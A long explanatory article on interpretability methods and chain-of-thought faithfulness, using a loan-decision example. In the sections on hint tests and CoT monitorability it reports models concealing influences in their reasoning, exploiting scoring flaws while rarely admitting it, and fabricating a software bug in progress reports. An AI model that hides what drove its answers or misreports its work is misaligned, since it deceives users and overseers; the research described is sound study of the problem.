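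The study also found that very little of the activity carries these steps. The researchers built representations of the intermediate facts without using the lens, then split each into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation. But swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials on 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

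Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes. They take no position on whether the models have experiences, and the comparison isn't needed to explain why a model answered 8. The lens can only identify ideas that have a single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, but not how the model relates them. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article by outsiders, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

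### Information that is present but not used

An easier way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the input from the network's activations. For example, if a probe can predict an applicant's age from the activations of a lender's network, those activations contain information about age, but the network does not necessarily use it.

If the loan model had a fourth unit that copied the applicant's age but had an output weight of zero, a probe could predict her age perfectly, but changing that unit would not affect her score. Even in a model that computes nothing about age, a probe could guess age from the units that count accounts if older people in the lender's records tend to have more accounts. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

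Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate the difference with passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever they asked the model to do, but swapping it for "French" affected only some tasks.

| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | The answer changes from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | The answer changes from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
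| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | The model still detects an inserted French sentence |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model clearly uses information about the language when it writes Spanish, but it must get that information from somewhere other than the representation the researchers swapped. So an intervention that has no effect shows only that the model doesn't use one representation for one task, and the model may still get the same information from elsewhere.

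Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, raise the same objection to probes and extend it to sparse autoencoders, since an internal feature can help reconstruct an activation without causing anything. They work for Guide Labs, which builds models with concepts imposed during training, so they stand to benefit from the weaknesses of other methods. The objection is still sound, as the combined direction for divorce and illness shows.

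### Attributions for internal features

Testing thousands of internal features one by one takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful if attribution methods could identify the important ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, and found attributions to be a poor guide to the direction of an internal feature's effect. The researchers trained probes on the 32,768 internal features of a sparse autoencoder to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used SHAP and other methods to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a probe's output. They then changed the internal features in GPT-2 itself and measured how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

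For the more complex of the two probes, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a one-step gradient method correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.80, but with the measured size of the effects at no more than 0.28. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they have identified what influences the model.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the internal features whose activity had changed, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.52 when they deleted the only word expressing an opinion. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of those deletions, so the deleted word did matter. The effect was probably spread over many internal features that each changed too little to detect.

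The study's design may account for part of the mismatch, because the attributions explain the probe, while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2. A probe can rely on information that GPT-2 ignores. But anyone who uses a probe to explain a model faces the same problem. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, so its figures may not hold elsewhere.

### Several explanations of one network

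Even if an explanation passes a test by intervention, another might pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case.

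The researchers first searched for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping every remaining part that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its units as logical operations consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a very simple function.

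They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching the network for places where the intermediate steps might occur. To test a place, they replaced its activations with those from a run on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

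Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations found by the circuit method from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer spare units, but the decline levelled off after about four functions.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. If a network contains two circuits and either is enough alone, both can be real, just as Claude seems to reach the answer "Austin" by two routes. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because both passed a strict intervention test in the same network. Passing such a test therefore does not show that an explanation is the only correct one.

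Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may behave differently from toy networks. They did find 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they couldn't search its earlier layers. They also offer a reply on the field's behalf, that people may not need an explanation to be unique if it lets them predict and control a model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. That seems a good reply for an engineer who wants to correct a fault, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know *the* reason for a decision.

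### Random directions that score almost as well

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests distinguish good sparse autoencoders from bad ones. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right internal features.

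Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they restricted. In one version, the directions dⱼ were random and training could not change them. In another, training could change them only slightly. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random and fixed. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had learned meaningful features, the ordinary autoencoders should have scored much higher.

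The ordinary versions often did little better than the handicapped ones. The first test measured whether a language model could describe the internal features accurately enough to predict when they would be active. The handicapped versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. The second measured whether a single internal feature could identify a concept such as positive sentiment, and the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In the third, researchers edited facts inside the model, for instance to make it place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The handicapped versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

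However, the versions that came closest overall had directions that were only partly fixed. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Versions with completely fixed parts did worse, scoring about 0.6 on reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.79 for one with partly fixed directions. They scored roughly 0.6 on editing facts. When the weights that determine activity were fixed, only about 30% of the internal features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

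The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They point out that among tens of thousands of internal features, some will match a given concept by chance. A readable label such as "words expressing kindness" is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the concept of kindness.

### What successful interventions establish

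The best defence of these methods is that they let us predict what an intervention will do. If "spider" is an intermediate step, swapping it for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. The model could instead have still answered 8 or produced nonsense. Such predictions came true for 70% of prompts on two of the three models, with replacements chosen at random.

Korznikov and colleagues' results do not clearly weaken this defence. Their handicapped autoencoders did as well as ordinary ones at editing facts, but a training procedure selected which internal features to alter so that the edit would succeed. Given enough random directions, such a procedure can probably find some combination that works. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their directions in advance from unrelated texts and did not adjust them to produce the predicted answers. Korznikov and colleagues also did not test the Jacobian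 lens or transcoders, and they say their figures may not carry over to transcoders.

Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that, if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something in one situation should affect its behaviour in others where it doesn't say it. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one. The model had to write a progress report for each case, and another model scored the reports for dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it to 0.22, but did not change the score of the model without this training. On a second test of deception, removing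 such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

These successes make it hard to argue that researchers are merely reading the representations into the network, but they don't show that the explanation is complete or unique. An intervention can also create the mechanism it seems to reveal. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Méloux and colleagues discuss, warn that it may activate normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues replied partly that their explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. Both can be right, because a method that reliably controls a model may still misdescribe what the model does without the intervention.

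### What the applicant would learn

Suppose a second lender uses a different network:

S = 6 − a − 3 ReLU(2 − a) − 2m.

It gives every applicant the same score as the first. With up to two accounts, 6 − a − 3(2 − a) equals 2a, and with more than two the score is 6 − a. But the mechanism is different. The first lender awards two points for each account and subtracts three for each one beyond two. The second starts everyone with six points, then subtracts one for each account and three for each account short of two.

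We can distinguish these lenders by looking inside their networks, but not by testing inputs and outputs alone. At the first lender, setting the unit for accounts beyond two to zero raises our applicant's score from −2 to 10. At the second, the unit for accounts short of two is already zero in her case, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Tracing the mechanism would therefore give her true information that she couldn't get from an attribution or a counterfactual. But it wouldn't change what she should do, since both lenders would approve her if she closed three accounts.

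Knowing the mechanism would matter more to her if a large network inferred something that isn't in her file. Suppose it estimated her ethnicity from her address and spending, then lowered her score because of that estimate. An attribution would list only her address and spending. A probe might show that the network contains information about ethnicity, and an intervention could provide evidence that this information lowered her score. She could use that evidence to challenge the refusal.

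The lender couldn't as easily use these methods to clear itself. If its researchers found no internal feature for ethnicity, the effect might be spread over many features, as it seems to have been for the deleted words in film reviews. If they found one and removing it changed nothing, the network might still use ethnicity through another representation, just as Claude used another representation to continue writing Spanish. And if the lender counted six open accounts against her, she couldn't learn from tracing the calculation whether it was right to do so.

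## Explanations a model gives in words

Tracing the computation inside a network takes specialists with access to its weights. If the lender uses a language model, the applicant can ask it why her application was refused and get a reply in fluent English within seconds. That reply is another output of the same network, and it may or may not describe the computation that led to the refusal.

A language model writes one token at a time, running the network once for each token on all the text so far, including its own earlier words. If this text contains the applicant's file, the word "refused" and her question, the model computes a likely continuation. Training has made it good at writing sentences that people accept as reasons for refusing a loan. "You missed a payment" is such a sentence, whether or not the missed payment affected the decision.

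A model's explanation in words can include something that doesn't represent its reasoning, or leave out something that was causally important. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that warns models against both errors.

### Before the answer or after it

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, while a rationale is a justification it writes afterwards. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collected rationales by asking models to justify an answer they had already given, without changing it.

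A rationale written after the answer comes too late to have caused it, but a chain of thought can cause the answer, because the model computes the answer from a text that includes the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. If the reasoning is unfaithful, there may also be a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Researchers can look for a shortcut by replacing the reasoning with dots. If the model still refuses the applicant, it didn't need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Like a rationale, this extra text comes too late to have caused the answer, even though it appears before it.

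Explanations in words can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict what a model would do with altered inputs, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can improve predictions by revealing a model's general tendencies, even if it doesn't describe how the model computed a particular answer.

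Models do worse when asked for a counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between suggesting changes that reverse the answer and suggesting small changes. Without further instructions, models suggested changes so large that they were trivially valid, like telling our applicant to have two accounts and a clean record when closing three accounts would be enough. The models didn't try to predict their own response to the changed input, and telling them to do so didn't help significantly.

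*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at giving counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. One way of prompting made the suggested changes smaller and closer to what people would pick out, but less faithful. A lender that judged these explanations by how sensible they look would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

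### The hint test

Researchers mostly test chains of thought by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses the following steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

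Suppose the lender's language model approves the applicant's sister, who has two accounts and one missed payment. Someone then adds a note to her file that the branch manager would refuse her. The model now refuses her, and its reasoning mentions only the missed payment, which was already in her file when the model approved her.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young recounts, they added biasing cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or putting the right answer in the same position every time. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

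In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than faithful ones, so length doesn't indicate faithfulness. When further training taught models to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

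Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint, but had little to do with model size.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Share of reasoning texts that acknowledge it |
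|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading key expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates depend partly on how the texts are judged. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure first searched for telltale words and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9% for the professor's opinion under the main method. Evidently many texts mention the professor without treating the opinion as the reason for the answer.

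The results for DeepSeek-R1 also vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) found 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young found 74.8%. As possible reasons for his higher figure, Young suggests more explicit hints, a more generous judge and changes to the model. A single percentage means little without the test that produced it. Comparisons within one study are safer, and Chua and Evans found 59% for R1 but 7% for a DeepSeek model without the special training.

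Another of Young's findings may matter more to an applicant. He searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The word search is crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. Someone who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the reasoning mentions it.

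### Measurements on newer models

The problem persists in newer models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and took as a baseline how often it chose the hinted answer when given no hint. Every model followed simple hints more often than this baseline. The rate at which a model followed a hint without mentioning it exceeded the baseline by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and a model from Nvidia, the lowest of the eleven, and by 38 points for GPT-5.5, the highest.

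Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied a more natural kind of influence. They told 15 models about the user's politics or other preferences and asked for opinions, for instance on a county's vote about resettling refugees. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer.

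All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as one that fetches emails, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated the preference directly. A language model that assesses loans would probably get the credit file from a database, so its reasoning may be less informative than tests with hints in the user's message suggest.

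Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. If a lender's model rated applicant A riskier than B in one answer and B riskier than A in another, both explanations might read well, but at least one would support a false conclusion.

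### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats every omission as unfaithfulness, although a network performs many operations at once and a short text must omit most of them. In cases that had failed the hint test, they replaced the reasoning with dots, and in many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, although it did not mention the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that doesn't mention it.

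They also had three small models write many chains of thought for each question. They argue that if one chain leaves out the hint only to save space, another should sometimes include it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of sixteen chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, writing more chains made little difference.

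The 90% is less impressive than it seems, because if each text has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of sixteen will mention it 89% of the time. An applicant who asks for one explanation has a 13% chance of getting one that mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But the two prompts in the hint test differ only in the hint. If someone asks why the model refused the sister after approving her earlier, the answer is the manager's note, and an explanation that leaves it out doesn't answer the question, even if the rest is accurate.

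### When the model has to write out the steps

A stronger reply to the pessimistic results is that when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the important steps should appear in that text. A network has a fixed number of layers, so each run can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. A model can do some arithmetic within one run, as the traced calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 showed, but for longer calculations it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish reasoning text that is part of the computation from text that merely rationalises an answer.

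METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The problems weren't multiple-choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that required such writing, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

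This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that in a dream it was told to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under the relaxed definition because the text includes the clue's steps. When the researchers required the text to acknowledge the clue, models often failed, even with complex clues. The steps may be enough for someone watching for suspicious behaviour. A separate detector, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. But the steps are not enough for someone who wants to know where an answer came from, because the model can attribute them to a false source such as the dream.

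Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in their eleven models. When a hint required a calculation, most models rarely followed it without saying so. But the researchers can't tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't work it out or because it was less willing to use it. Most of the models needed to write out their reasoning to multiply large numbers, but writing it out raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. Models also often described following a hint even when they could have worked it out silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training, so a different kind of training might remove it.

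This reply is not very reassuring about loans, because combining six accounts with one missed payment takes very few steps, and a large model could probably do it without writing anything. Reasoning text may also become less informative than it is now. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Can models report their internal states?

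A model's rationale would be more trustworthy if the model could detect what had happened inside itself. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the state it describes helps to cause the report. To test for this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state and checked whether the model's report changed.

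Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. Without the injection, it reported nothing unusual. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 passed this test about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that other details in their reports, such as how intense the thought was, may be made up.

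In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense. In its next reply, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. So a model's account of an earlier output can draw on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. The account can also be wrong, as it was here, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

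In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers kept the visible text the same, altered the hidden activations at different positions, and identified internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and at which position. This supports a causal link between the change and the report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes less favourable evidence from Song and colleagues, who compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed. Even the successful experiments concern a single concept or position, which is far simpler than the reasons for refusing a loan.

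### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of example explanations of what internal features represent, how activations affect one another, and which input tokens influence an output. Models trained on these examples could explain some new cases. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even if the other model was much more capable.

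*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage needn't involve introspection, because a model already works with its own patterns of activity, while another model has to learn to translate them. The objection seems right, but an applicant would care only whether the explanation was accurate. For accuracy, the training examples are a bigger concern, because they come from methods with their own weaknesses. If the examples attribute a refusal to the missed payment because someone used an empty file as the baseline, the model will learn to do the same.

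Training can also produce reports that are correct for the wrong reason. Suppose a lender trains a language model to report the risk rating it computes internally for each loan applicant. If this rating always rises with the number of accounts in the training files, the model can learn to base its report on the number of accounts instead of the rating. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this causal bypass and find that ordinary training leads to it. They instead alter the internal value and train the model to report the altered value, so that counting accounts in the loan example would give the wrong report. This produced more accurate reports, particularly on data unlike the training data. A high score on ordinary test cases therefore doesn't show that a trained self-report depends on the internal state. Testing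 that requires changing the state and checking that the report changes with it.

### The comparison with human confabulation

People also misreport why they did things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people sometimes don't notice something that influenced them, or notice it but don't realize it had an effect. They proposed that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing the actual causes. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up account a confabulation. A language model's rationale is similar in that it gives a plausible cause, whether or not the model is sincere.

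Nisbett and Wilson's evidence suggests that a loan officer can't observe his own mental processes either, which is a reason to trust his account less but doesn't make a model's account more accurate. Psychologists also disagree about how far to take this evidence. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes a polarised debate between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who defended some uses of verbal reports. People's accounts can be better evidence in some situations than in others. If someone does a long multiplication on paper, the working is good evidence of how she reached the result because she needed it to get there, and the same holds for a model that has to write out its steps.

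The comparison also fails because a model is much easier to test. Nobody can make a loan officer forget a manager's note and decide the same case again, but a lender can run a model on the same file with and without the note. It should run each version several times because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A lender that passes on a model's explanation without checking it has less excuse than one that trusts its officer. If the model's explanation to our applicant is that it refused her because of the missed payment, the lender can delete the payment from her file and run the model again. If the model has learned the loan formula, it will still refuse her.

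## Models built to be explained

A lender can choose a model whose workings explain its decisions, instead of rerunning an applicant's file to check an explanation of an opaque one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should do this whenever a decision has serious consequences. Rudin thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

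### Rudin's argument and the dispute over accuracy

In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson respond to the objection that simpler models make more mistakes. They doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model. They recommend always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and complain that most people don't even try. A single mistake may be unacceptable in a high-stakes decision, but machine learning developed mainly for tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online adverts, where one mistake does little harm.

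Rudin claims that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones, chiefly when the data are tables of meaningful entries, such as credit files. One reason to believe her is that the same data usually allow many good models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, whom Madsen and colleagues cite, found that models with very different structures often perform equally well. One of these models may well be simple, but that isn't guaranteed and has to be checked for each dataset.

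The claim is much harder to defend for images and text. A weighted sum of the entries in a credit file can be a sensible model, but single pixels mean too little for a weighted sum of them to recognise a cat. Even if it could, thousands of weights would explain little. Rudin still thinks interpretable models are possible for such data, and her examples include computer vision. But these models have to extract features more meaningful than pixels or single words before they can apply a simple rule.

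### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first turns the raw input into a short list of concepts that people have named in advance. A second, usually simpler function then computes the output from those concepts alone.

Suppose a lender receives bank statements instead of credit files. A network reads the transactions and estimates the number of open accounts and missed payments, and the loan formula turns these two numbers into a score. One applicant has three open accounts and one missed payment, but the network also counts three closed accounts as open. It reports six open accounts, so her score is −2 and the lender refuses her. She can see this count and have an employee correct it to three, which raises her score to 1 and gets her the loan. She still can't tell why the network miscounted, because the way it reads the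 transactions is as opaque as before.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two steps:

- In independent training, the second step learns from the true concepts that people have recorded.
- In sequential training, the first step learns to predict the concepts, and the second step then learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both steps learn at once, and the program minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and in the final output.

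### When a concept carries something else

Joint training can lead the network to put extra information into the concepts. Suppose people in the east of a city default more often than people in the west with the same records. The network can improve its predictions by outputting 1.4 missed payments for an applicant from the east and 0.6 for one from the west, though each has missed one. Both numbers round to 1, so a check of the concepts finds no mistakes. But if both applicants have three accounts, the applicant from the west scores 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and gets the loan, while the one from the east scores 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 and doesn't. The lender would explain both decisions by citing three accounts and one missed payment.

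Researchers call this concept leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network that classifies people as male or female stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's predictions worse, and often makes them better.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by the accuracy it adds. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 85%, the other five points must come from something else. This method can miss leakage in a model whose accuracy stays below the limit. The paper also notes that correcting a leaky model's concept values can make its predictions less accurate. For example, an employee who replaces 1.4 with 1 corrects the number of missed payments but removes the information about the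 district.

Training the steps one after the other doesn't solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage there too. A stricter remedy is to round the concept scores before the second step, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard bottleneck. Both applicants, with one missed payment each, would then score 1 and get the loan. But rounding also throws away information that may be useful, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the output to the listed concepts can make a model considerably worse at its task. That is a reasonable defence of leakage in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a lender has to know whether the extra information is about where people live.

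Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its answers either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four kinds of model as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the correct answer than the true concepts do. In one training run of each, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a version that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, and an energy-based version scored only 0.002. The energy-based version scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, which therefore explain almost nothing about its answers.

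### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who criticised probes and sparse autoencoders, have built a bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They define inherent interpretability relative to a particular kind of explanation and a set of changes to the model or its input. To qualify, a model must meet five conditions, and the table shows ways a lender's model could fail them.

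| Condition | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | The explanation mentions age, but the score doesn't use it |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of a change | It implies that removing a missed payment adds two points, but the score rises by one |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for such changes | A test sets "accounts beyond two" to zero for someone with six accounts |
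| Interpretation | The description of each quantity is accurate | "Missed payments" also contains the applicant's district |
| Coverage | The explained quantities account for a large enough share of the output, and the rest is reported | The named concepts account for a tenth of the score |

If Δ is the actual change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, the two agree when |Δ − Δ̂| is no larger than a stated tolerance.

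A leaky concept can meet the first three conditions. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but the label describes only part of what changed. The conditions also don't require people to understand the whole network, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that anyone does.

### Splitting the score of a word

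For each word that Steerling-8B could write, it computes a score. Just before this, a concept module divides the activations of the last layer, h, into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Each Kᵢ is the direction for a named concept, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is. The Uⱼ are directions for concepts that the model learned without labels, and the uⱼ are their activities. The residual ε is the rest of h. The score of a word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so each of these parts contributes to it separately.

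Suppose the word is "refused" and its score is 5. The concept "missed payments" might contribute 1.8, "debt" 1.0, unlabelled concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.7. Removing only the "missed payments" contribution at this last step lowers the score to exactly 3.2.

The parts add up exactly because the residual ε is defined as the remainder, so they would do so even if the directions were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a split with a large residual would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They therefore train the model to keep the residual small, partly by switching it off at random.

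To measure their success, Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the contributions from named concepts, unlabelled concepts and the residual, ignoring signs, and calculate the share that doesn't come from the residual. The average is 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% for the version trained to follow instructions. But this share includes about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, three times the number of named ones, so a lender couldn't tell an applicant that named concepts explain 88% of what the model wrote. Ignoring signs can also be misleading. If named concepts contribute 5, unlabelled ones −5 and the residual 1, the measure gives 10/11, or 91%, although the concepts cancel out, leaving a total equal to the residual. Removing the residual would raise the measure to 100%, but the researchers kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

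The split also covers only the last step. It might show how much "missed payments" contributed to "refused", but not how the earlier layers computed "missed payments".

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect. This isn't quite right, because the concepts contribute to the score of every word, but it is fair to doubt how much the model relies on them in the way their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's direction to earlier layers and checking whether the model wrote about that concept. After the main training, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them.

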